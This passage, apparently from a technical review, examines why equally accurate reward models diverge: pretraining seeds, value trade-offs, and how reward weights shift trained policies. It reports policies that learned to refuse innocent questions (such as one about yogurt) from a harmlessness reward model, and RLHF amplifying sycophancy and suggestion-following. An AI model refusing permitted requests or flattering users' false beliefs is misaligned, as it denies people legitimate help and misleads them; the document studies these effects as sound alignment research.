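The training method also determined whether a leaning could be undone. In Llama models that already favoured one party's answers, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the leaning. DPO on balanced data changed it little, and returning the most extreme models to neutral took a clear majority of opposing examples. Liu and colleagues tested only policies, but DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as ordinary reward models, so a balanced preference dataset may not be enough to cancel a leaning that a reward model inherits.

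### When only the pretraining seed differs

Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in architecture, size and training text, so comparisons between them can't show which of these matters. A stricter test changes only the random seed of pretraining, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made such tests easier by releasing 25 versions of BERT that differ only in that seed.

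Yang and Park (2026) ran a much larger experiment with very small models in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so a model had to work out something like a map to predict the statements well.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two regions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle, which guessing would achieve 6% of the time.

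The pretraining losses of all 278 models fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models scored 0.30 or more. Selecting the tenth of models with the lowest pretraining loss would have found only two of them. Testing on familiar examples would not have identified them either, because the median accuracy there was 0.89 and models that failed on the mixed examples often did as well as those that succeeded.

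The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation in accuracy. In a smaller test on seven models picked to cover the whole range, it explained 90%.

#### Copying a representation and copying behaviour

Yang and Park suspected that the successful models had formed better internal maps. To test this, they took two models that generalised poorly and trained them to reproduce the hidden activations of one of the best models on ordinary pretraining text. They continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed regions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Tying each model to its own original activations, as a control, did not produce a similar improvement, so the gain came from the other model's representation.

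Yang and Park trained the poor models to match the good model's next-token predictions. The models' top predictions then agreed on 83% to 84% of tokens, up from 81%, but accuracy on mixed regions stayed at 0.07. Two models can therefore make very similar predictions and still respond differently to later training.

In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates directly to the hidden representation, and accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Accuracy did not improve when they used shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position. This confirms that an accurate map is enough for good generalisation and that copying another model's map recovered only part of the possible gain.

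The copying result also held in real but small language models. Yang and Park used Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, each available in ten versions with different pretraining seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) had examined fifty such pretraining runs and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds. The new task was to combine two facts about invented people, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city belongs to. Copying a strong model's deep-layer representation raised the accuracy of the weakest 160-million-parameter model from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that used the weak model's own representation reached 0.26. Copying early layers did not improve accuracy beyond the control.

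#### What carries over to reward models

The main task was geometric, and the Pythia task was factual. Neither involved values, preference data or a reward model, and every question had a correct answer. The experiments therefore don't measure how much a pretraining seed changes a reward model's weighting of honesty and kindness.

The problem is similar for a reward model, though, because it also starts from a pretrained representation and learns a new task from data that cover only some combinations of features. Training pairs in which honesty and kindness rise together correspond to the examples from a single region, and trade-offs between them correspond to the mixed examples. Good results on pairs like those in training would not show how the model handles the trade-offs.

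Two pretraining runs that differ only in their seed might produce the opposite encodings in the nine-to-one example. Reward models built on them would fit tied training pairs equally well but rank the blunt and evasive replies in opposite orders.

A developer with only one of these base models would not discover the difference by repeating the preference training, because every repetition would start from the same representation. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed of reward models and found that the seed affected the models' disagreements on new responses. Most developers can't do this at full scale, since each extra seed requires another complete pretraining run. Inspecting the base model is not yet a reliable substitute for varying the seed. Yang and Park's best predictor before fine-tuning, a simple probe of the hidden representation, placed only seven of the 15 good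 models in its top tenth.

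## How far equally accurate reward models diverge on new responses

The closest real counterparts to models A and B are the reward models in a 2023 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. These models had different pretraining seeds but shared their training data and had nearly the same accuracy. Later studies cover larger and more capable reward models but seldom hold both training data and accuracy constant.

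### Measuring disagreement

Top-choice agreement is the share of prompts on which two reward models pick the same response out of n candidates. Models that chose at random would agree 1/n of the time. With two candidates, the measure is ordinary pairwise agreement. It treats all mismatches alike, even when the two chosen responses are almost equally good.

Cross-scoring accounts for the size of the mismatch. One reward model picks the best response, and another scores it. If the second model's score is nearly as high as the first's, the disagreement matters little.

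Rank correlation measures how similarly two reward models order a set of responses. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks, so it is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It should be computed separately for each prompt, because the models' rewards can differ by a constant for each prompt without affecting behaviour.

None of these measures shows what a disagreement is about. If two models disagree about values, their scores should differ in a consistent direction on trade-off pairs, with A favoring the more honest reply and B the kinder one. A disagreement about length or style should shrink after an editor gives the responses the same length and format. Noise should show neither pattern. The random seed can cause any of these disagreements. It can change how a model weighs values, so a disagreement that comes from the seed isn't necessarily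 trivial.

### Twenty-five reward models from one procedure

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

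Two of the tasks used human preferences, one about summaries of Reddit posts and the other about helpful replies in a conversation. At the largest size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The smaller models were slightly less accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points. From these figures alone, a developer would have had little reason to prefer one reward model to another.

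A policy then generated new responses, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same response.

| Candidates | Chance | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
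| 4 | 25% | 62% | 74% | 67% | 75% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |

With 16 candidates, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time on both tasks. With 64 candidate summaries, they agreed 26% of the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run differ only in their fine-tuning seed, so their disagreements come from fine-tuning alone. Models that also differed in pretraining seed disagreed substantially more.

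Agreement falls with more candidates because a larger set contains more good responses that are close in score. The smallest summary models that shared a pretraining run agreed on 90% of pairs, almost exactly as often as A and B do in the two-value example at ρ = 0.8. With 16 candidates, these summary models agreed 70% of the time. A and B would probably agree about as often, and so would return different responses to roughly three prompts in ten.

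#### How much the mismatches cost

Cross-scoring shows that the mismatches were not all between near-equals. In the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues had each of the largest reward models pick the best of 64 candidates, and then compared three average scores for the picks:

| Which model scored the pick | Average score |
|---|---|
| The reward model that made it | 2.88 |
| Reward models with the same pretraining | 2.63 |
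| Reward models with different pretraining | 2.35 |

The selecting model scored a randomly chosen summary at 0.67 on average and the summaries it selected 2.21 points higher. That gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining.

If two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances, the share of the gain that also appears in the second model's scores equals the correlation between the two sets of scores. Under that assumption, these percentages correspond to correlations of 0.89 and 0.76. Applying the earlier formula for pairwise agreement to the first row of the agreement table gives almost the same values, 0.90 and 0.77. A and B would have a correlation of 0.77 at a ρ of about 0.3. By this measure, changing the pretraining seed made the real reward models differ more than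 the different weightings make A and B differ at ρ = 0.8.

Larger reward models did not agree more often. For summaries, top-choice agreement between models with different pretraining was 45% at the smallest size, 39% at the middle size and 40% at the largest, again with 16 candidates. The gap between these models and those with the same pretraining narrowed, but only because agreement between the latter fell from 70% to 57%. The experiment stopped at 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish what happens in today's much larger models.

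Equally accurate models can disagree even on familiar pairs. Two models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs could in principle disagree on as many as 57% of them, if they never made the same mistake. The change in responses therefore can't explain all of the disagreement on new responses.

#### Disagreement during reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the change in responses matters by comparing the same reward models' rankings as a policy trained. Every 2,000 steps, the policy wrote five summaries of each post in a validation set, and the reward models ranked them. The average Spearman correlation between reward models fell as training went on, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models with different pretraining again agreed substantially less than those with the same pretraining.

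Underspecification would predict this, since the policy moves towards responses that the preference data cover poorly. Another possible cause is that reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so their scores differ less, and small differences are easier to reverse than large ones. Rank correlation could then fall even if the reward models' weightings differed no more on the new responses than on the old ones.

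#### Habits the reward models shared

Labellers in the two preference tasks judged whether a summary was good or a reply was helpful, so the disagreement rates don't separate values from style, ability or noise.

The reward models also shared faults, which a measure of disagreement can't detect. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write summaries, the summaries became much longer under every reward model they examined, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After training with three of the five reward models, roughly half of the policies' replies did. Combining several reward models, which a later section discusses, did not remove these faults.

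### Noise from fine-tuning

Two more recent studies repeated only the last stage of training, so they mainly measure noise. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) put ten linear heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained one head together with the model, then froze the model and trained all ten heads on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs.

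The ten heads scored the same response differently, with a variance typically above 3. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset.

However, heads with different gaps can still rank responses the same way, as heads with gaps of 2 and 6 would. The heads also shared their features and data, and with far more pairs than weights, the log loss should have a single minimum that all ten would reach with enough training. Their second stage of training lasted only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so the differences probably reflect different starting weights and unfinished training more than lasting ambiguity in the preferences.

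*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five different seeds and tested the resulting models on RewardBench 2. The variation across seeds was about 0.011 in the overall score but 0.072 on one part of the benchmark. The paper attributes the larger variation to the difficulty of resolving subtle preferences. An average over several skills can therefore hide instability in one of them.

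### What accuracy predicts about use

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model works in practice. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories. Most use a best-of-four format, in which guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests.

Reward models with almost the same overall score can have quite different strengths. The table compares three from the published results.

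| Category | Llama 3.1 70B, trained for the study | Skywork, built on Gemma 2 27B | Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.1 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| Factuality | 81.3 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
| Precise instructions | 41.9 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| Safety | 88.4 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| Staying on topic | 86.5 | 93.2 | 96.6 |
| Ties | 88.3 | 82.6 | 67.4 |

The "ties" category uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

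The Llama model leads the Gemma model by almost eight points on factuality and trails it by almost six on safety. Both differences are about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The models may balance honesty and caution differently, but the scores aren't enough to establish that. A reward model can score low on factuality because it gives accuracy little weight, or because it gives accuracy plenty of weight but fails to detect errors. The models also differ in size, base model and training data.

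#### Best-of-n selection

Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding, factual recall and following instructions. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result on these tests.

That correlation is high, but the 113 models ranged widely in quality, and much of the correlation comes from differences between weak and strong models. It leaves about a quarter of the variation in results unexplained, and it doesn't help a developer choose between two reward models with the same score.

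#### Reinforcement learning

Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, with 17 different reward models, then tested the resulting policies on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that a version trained with DPO scored. Only the weakest reward models did clearly worse.

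Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, for example when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was used to train the Tulu policy. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

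Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the same pretrained model, so sharing one isn't enough to make a reward model suit a policy. Instruction tuning matters too, perhaps because the policy writes responses unlike those the reward model can judge well, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

These results show that equally accurate reward models can have very different effects on the same policy. They don't show that the policies ended up with different values, because most of the tests had correct answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) comes closer to addressing values. It examined five popular reward models in detail, drew on a wider pool of 27, and found that models with higher scores on the original RewardBench were not always less socially biased.

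### Comparisons of current reward models

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) compares how five public reward models rank responses chosen for their bearing on values. The models include three from the Skywork V2 series and one built on Gemma 2 27B. The responses deal with harmful requests, political questions, feedback on users' work and job recommendations. For each harmful request, the responses include a refusal, a softened answer and a more harmful one.

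The researchers also built a reward model whose score is an explicit weighted sum of 89 graded criteria. On harmful requests, a version of it had Spearman correlations of 0.69 to 0.91 with the public reward models when Gemma or Qwen supplied the grades. If the scores were normally distributed, two models with correlations in that range would prefer the same response in about 75% to 87% of pairs. The main version agreed with the public models about as closely as they agreed with one another.

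When GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, supplied the grades and most of the rewritten responses, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.50. Both cases used the same criteria, but the researchers refitted the criteria's weights for each grader.

These disagreements are better evidence of differences in values than those over Reddit summaries, because the candidate responses differed in how far they complied with a harmful request. But the reward models were not equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in ability. On RewardBench 2, the largest Skywork V2 model in the comparison scores 84.1 and the Gemma model 76.7. Gaebler and colleagues also caution that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, since existing reward models may share a tendency to reward sycophancy.

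#### Disagreement when the criteria are the same

Some developers skip preference training and prompt a general language model to grade responses against written criteria. Two such graders can disagree even though neither has learned its own weighting from preference data. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same criteria for judging writing. The two models graded four responses to each of 200 prompts and agreed on 77.9% of the pairs where both had a preference. For 89.5% of prompts, they shared at least one top-ranked response, counting ties for first place.

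A disagreement rate of about 20% is therefore possible without any intended difference in values. The two graders may have read the criteria differently, noticed different flaws, or weighted unstated qualities differently.

Graders probably disagree more when the criteria are vague. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared its AI graders with Claude Sonnet 4.6 using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order. Tau was 0.745 for one concrete measure of behaviour and 0.438 for a reward based on a one-sentence description of what the user wanted to hear. If there are no ties, those values mean the graders ordered about 87% and 72% of pairs the same way. The gap may partly reflect the choice of grader, because a small Llama model assigned the vaguer scores and GPT-4.1 mini assigned the more concrete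 ones.

#### Disagreement about style

*RMGAP* measures how well reward models follow preferences about style. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, along with prompts that each call for one of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the terse, formal response, while a request to explain it at a workshop for teenagers calls for a casual one.

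The best of 24 reward models chose correctly on 70% of pairs but identified the right response among all four only about 49% of the time. Style can therefore produce many errors even when the prompt makes the preference clear. Researchers who don't control for style could mistake these errors for a difference in values.

### A refusal that one model rewarded and another penalised

In a case from October 2026, two reward models disagreed about a recognisable kind of behaviour. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained policies to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with a separate reward model for each quality. They then rescored the finished policies' responses with reward models not used in the training.

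When the instructions put most of the weight on harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF prompts refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while the held-out harmlessness model penalised them. This happened with every training method in the comparison.

Lee and colleagues' two harmlessness models show that reward models with the same stated purpose can score the same behaviour in opposite ways, and that a policy can learn the behaviour from one of them. They don't show how equally accurate models diverge, because they were not matched for accuracy or training data. A positive or negative score also means little on its own, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The policies' learned refusals are stronger evidence, since they suggest that the reward model used in training scored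 refusals above helpful answers.

The preference data are a likely cause. The harmlessness model learned from HH-RLHF's deliberately provocative prompts, on which refusing is often the right response, so refusing and avoiding harm are hard to tell apart in that data. They differ on a question about yogurt, where refusing avoids no harm. Lee and colleagues did not find the problem on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful.

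Evaluating with the held-out models also changed how the training methods compared. Rewards-in-Context, which teaches a policy to imitate responses with given reward scores, fell well behind the reinforcement learning methods. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the particular reward models rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

The same study compared its training reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness on responses from a policy that had not yet trained on either reward. The two models put only 26% of pairs in the same order, and their Spearman correlation was about −0.65. If two reward models combined harmlessness and helpfulness in the proportions that A and B use for honesty and kindness, the earlier formula with ρ = −0.65 would give their scores a correlation of about −0.1. They would agree on slightly fewer than half of all pairs.

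## Why the weights matter once values conflict

A developer can rely on the flat maximum only while values rise and fall together. At ρ = 0.8, reward models A and B rank about 89% of pairs the same way, but at a strongly negative ρ they agree on fewer than half. In a 1978 report for the US Office of Naval Research, McClelland argued that negative correlations are normal whenever people have a real decision to make.

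### The argument from trade-offs

The argument has four steps:

1. If two features have a correlation of zero or more, evaluations made with equal weights correlate at least 0.71 with those made with any other positive weights.
2. People who are choosing, rather than predicting, need to consider only undominated options. An option is undominated if no available alternative matches it on every value and beats it on at least one.
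3. Among undominated options, a gain on one value costs something on another, so the values are negatively correlated.
4. When that correlation is strong, the evaluations depend heavily on the weights.

McClelland accepted the theorems behind the first step but objected to carrying them over from prediction to choice. An admissions committee can prefer an applicant with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5 without using weights, but it needs them to compare applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other. Test scores and grades are positively correlated across all applicants. But once the committee sets aside everyone who is worse than another applicant on one measure and no better on the other, whoever has the better test score among the rest has the worse grades.

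With two values, the rank correlation among undominated options is therefore exactly −1. The ordinary correlation, which determines how closely two weightings agree, can lie anywhere between 0 and −1. To find typical figures, McClelland described the best available options by the curve xᵃ + yᵃ = 1, where x and y are the two values on a scale from 0 to 1. Every gain on one value requires an equal loss on the other when a is 1, but some option is nearly perfect on both when a is large. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the weights of reward models A and B to these curves.

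| a | Best balanced option | Correlation among undominated options | Value lost, by A's weights, if B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 on both | −1.00 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.71 on both | −0.93 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.79 on both | −0.86 | 24% |
| 8 | 0.92 on both | −0.73 | 8% |

McClelland considered values of a from 1 to 8 realistic, which give typical correlations of about −0.7 to −1.0. Two practical examples fell in that range. Among eight undominated cars, quality and low cost had a correlation of −0.87. In a choice of police ammunition, stopping power and avoidance of serious injury had a correlation of −0.98.

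When the correlation between two values is −0.93, evaluations that weight them equally explain only about 12% of the variance in evaluations that use weights of 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 80% when the values are uncorrelated.

#### Choosing one option

That comparison covers every option, but a decision-maker picks only one, so McClelland also calculated how much value the chosen option delivers. On the curve with a = 2, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 select an option that scores 0.95 on the first value and 0.32 on the second. Equal weights select the option that scores 0.71 on both. The equal-weights choice is worth 90% of the best option when judged by the unequal weights, even though equal weights explain so little of the variance.

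Reversing the weights loses much more value, because it leads to choosing the option with 0.32 and 0.95, which is worth only 60% of the best. A's and B's weights are reversed in exactly this way. Judged by the people's equal weights, each of them would choose an option about 11% below the best.

The order of importance mattered more than the exact numbers. If the true weight on a value is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 returns at least 95% of the attainable value on the same curve. McClelland's argument is therefore compatible with a modest version of the flat maximum, in which weights can be imprecise as long as they rank the values correctly. A and B don't meet this condition because they rank honesty and kindness in opposite orders.

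When only a few options can win, changing the weights can switch the choice abruptly from one to another. In the ammunition study, experts rated 80 types, but only three could have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Weights of 0.75 on stopping power and 0.25 on avoiding injury select one extreme, the reverse weights select the other, and equal weights select a compromise.

With more values, the conflict between any two becomes weaker on average. If every pair among k values has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.14 for eight values. But the guarantee for equal weights weakens too. With eight values and a correlation of −0.11 between each pair, equal weights could explain as little as 3% of the variance in the true evaluations.

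### How often responses present a trade-off

The second step, restricting attention to undominated options, is the hardest to apply to reward models, because a reward model scores whatever responses it receives, including some that are worse than the alternatives on every value. If all the weights are positive, two reward models can disagree only about trade-off pairs. In the two-value example, the share of such pairs is arccos(ρ)/π.

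| ρ | Trade-off pairs | A and B: correlation | A and B: agreement | A or B with the people's weighting: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.95 | 89% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 70% | 85% |
| −0.8 | 80% | −0.38 | 37% | 69% |

At ρ = 0.8, one response beats the other on both values in four pairs out of five, and any positive weighting ranks those pairs correctly. At ρ = −0.8, A and B disagree on more than half of pairs, though each still matches the people's ranking on about 69% of all pairs.

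The second step fits best-of-n selection better than it fits random pairs. When the weights are positive, the winner is always undominated, meaning that no other candidate is better on every value. For two uncorrelated values, an average of about 3.4 out of 16 candidates (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16) are undominated. Changing the weights can change the winner only within this small group, where the values conflict.

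A policy can also avoid a trade-off by writing a better reply. A and B would both score a reply as candid as the blunt one and as warm as the evasive one above either of them. McClelland set aside decisions with a nearly perfect option because nobody needs help with them. Many of the prompts a chatbot receives may have a nearly perfect reply, so correlations typical of difficult human decisions may overstate the conflict between values.

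In real responses, conflict is common for some values and prompts and uncommon for others. Truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback, while the harmlessness and helpfulness models that Lee and colleagues compared had a rank correlation of about −0.65.

A negative correlation would do less damage if it were already present in the training pairs. At ρ = −0.8, about 100 pairs are typically enough to favour the people's weighting over A by 14 to 1, compared with about 1,000 pairs at ρ = 0.8. The labels would look almost random, because most pairs are nearly tied overall and even the people's own weighting predicts only 56% of their choices. But the labels would still provide a lot of information about the weights. The problem arises when a developer trains a reward model on pairs whose values agree and then uses it on responses whose values conflict.

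### From the weights to the trained policy

Disagreement about pairs doesn't show how far two policies would drift apart. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the answer follows from the ideal policy, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ). The average of any measurable property g under the new policy is

new average of g = E[g × e^(r/λ)] / E[e^(r/λ)]

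where E is an average over the starting policy's responses to one prompt. Subtracting the old average gives

change in g = Cov(g, e^(r/λ)) / E[e^(r/λ)]

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result and uses it to explain why training can make a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/λ. A property therefore becomes more common if the starting policy's higher-scoring responses have it more often, even if the reward model gives it no weight.

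For normally distributed features and a score that is a weighted sum, the approximation becomes exact. Let f be the list of features, measured from their averages, w the list of weights and Σ the table of the features' variances and covariances. The logarithm of the starting probability density is −½fᵀΣ⁻¹f plus a constant. Multiplying the density by e^(r/λ) adds wᵀf/λ, and completing the square gives

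−½(f − Σw/λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − Σw/λ) + constant

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, but its average has moved by

shift = Σw/λ

If honesty and kindness each have a variance of one across the starting policy's responses, this becomes

shift in honesty = (w₁ + ρw₂)/λ

shift in kindness = (w₂ + ρw₁)/λ

The difference between two independent responses from such a policy would have a variance of 2, instead of the 1 assumed for the training pairs. This changes the size of the shifts but not their signs or ratios. The table gives the results for λ = 1, with honesty first and kindness second.

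| ρ | Policy trained on A | Policy trained on B | Policy trained on the people's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.95, +0.85 | +0.85, +0.95 | +0.90, +0.90 |
| 0 | +0.75, +0.25 | +0.25, +0.75 | +0.50, +0.50 |
| −0.8 | +0.55, −0.35 | −0.35, +0.55 | +0.10, +0.10 |

At ρ = 0.8, the three policies would be hard to tell apart. At ρ = −0.8, A makes the policy more honest and less kind, and B does the opposite. Kindness falls under A even though A rewards it, because the honest responses that A favours are usually unkind. This indirect loss outweighs the direct reward whenever ρ is below −1/3. The gap between the A and B policies on each value is (1 − ρ)/(2λ), so it grows ninefold as ρ goes from 0.8 to −0.8.

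A developer who checked only the people's overall score might miss the difference. At ρ = −0.8, that score rises by 0.1 on average for all three policies, since the people would trade one unit of honesty for one of kindness. But the policies trained on A and B move much further from the starting policy for the same gain. If a developer adjusted λ to give all three the same KL divergence, training on A or B would produce only 55% of the gain from training on the people's own weighting, compared with 99% at ρ = 0.8.

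Best-of-n selection gives a similar result. Shapira and colleagues show that its effect on a property is n times the covariance between the property and the response's score quantile raised to the power n − 1. With normally distributed features and 16 candidates, A would raise honesty by 1.70 and lower kindness by 1.08 at ρ = −0.8. These shifts are larger than those at λ = 1 because best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank, so a conflict that shrinks the gaps between scores doesn't weaken the selection.

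#### Evidence from trained models

The ideal policy is a mathematical limit, but a related formula covers each step of actual training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that when a property depends only on the text of the prompt and response, an update changes its average by

Cov(new probability / old probability, property)

Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average trait in a population.

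Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions that came with four answer options and a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When only 25% (no better than guessing) or 10% were right, or when the training questions contained no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end of training. The model learned to follow suggestions because doing so correlated with being correct.

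The formula's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured one. The formula is an identity that would fail only through sampling error, so its accuracy isn't independent support for a theory of behaviour. It is more informative that an unrewarded habit grew so strong when it was correlated with success. This suggests that a policy could lose kindness through training on a reward model that never penalises kindness.

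The formula also can't predict a whole training run, because the covariances change as the policy changes. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of another small model during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that were positively correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, but most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

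### Disagreements that don't reach the policy

A reward model's ranking error on a test set may have no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in a reward model's scores by how they affect a policy trained with policy-gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement learning methods for language models.

| Error | Effect | Reason |
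|---|---|---|
| A wrong score that is below the policy's average score at the start | Usually harmless | The response tends to lose probability anyway |
| A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes | Harmless | A response's influence on training is proportional to its probability |
| A low score for a mediocre response | Can be helpful | The policy doesn't settle on the mediocre response |
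| A middling score for a bad response | Can be harmful | The policy may settle on the bad response for a long time |
| A higher score for a bad response than for the best one | Can be harmful | The policy can learn to produce the bad response |

The same reasoning applies to disagreements between A and B. If both models score two replies below the policy's average, ranking those replies in opposite orders makes little difference, because training will make both rarer.

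Rarity gives weaker protection because it depends on how long training lasts. Suppose the starting policy writes the blunt reply to the short-story question once in 1,000 times and otherwise writes the evasive one. Early in training, A's preference has almost no effect. But with λ = 0.1, the ideal policy for A would write the blunt reply about 13% of the time, because its odds rise by a factor of 148. The theorem of Shang and colleagues has the same limitation, since the longer training lasts, the rarer a response has to be for the theorem to guarantee that a wrong score is harmless.

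The helpful reward errors involve mediocre responses. In one simulation, the best response earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and the rest earned −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start of training, the policy concentrated on it and stalled. When Shang and colleagues lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

They found a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including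 cases in which the model learned both instructions from partial credit but not from the all-or-nothing reward.

A weighted sum of values also gives partial credit, because a kind but misleading reply still gets points for kindness. If kindness is much easier for a policy to learn than honesty, the policy might end up giving kind but misleading replies under both A and B. The value it learned would then depend more on the starting policy than on the weights. Nobody has tested this with values such as honesty and kindness.

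The classification doesn't yet identify the disagreements that matter in practice. Shang and colleagues derived it for simplified policies with a single prompt, then used it to adjust the usual measure of accuracy. The adjusted measure ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They tested it on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on rare responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts so little.

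#### How far apart the scores are

Another reason is reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the responses a policy is likely to write to a prompt. Razin and colleagues proved that nearly equal scores slow training, and derived a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. This bound is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times longer.

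To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of ArmoRM as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models. One was an artificial model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar scores, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

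In the first couple of training passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. But the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect models, and it could fall as training continued.

Conflict between values reduces reward variance, because a response's gain on one value offsets its loss on the other. As ρ falls from 0.8 to −0.8, the variance of A's score falls from 0.925 to 0.325, and the variance under the people's balanced weighting falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Without adjustment, a policy might therefore learn slowly when values conflict, and more slowly from the balanced weighting than from A or B. This would hide some of the effect of the weights.

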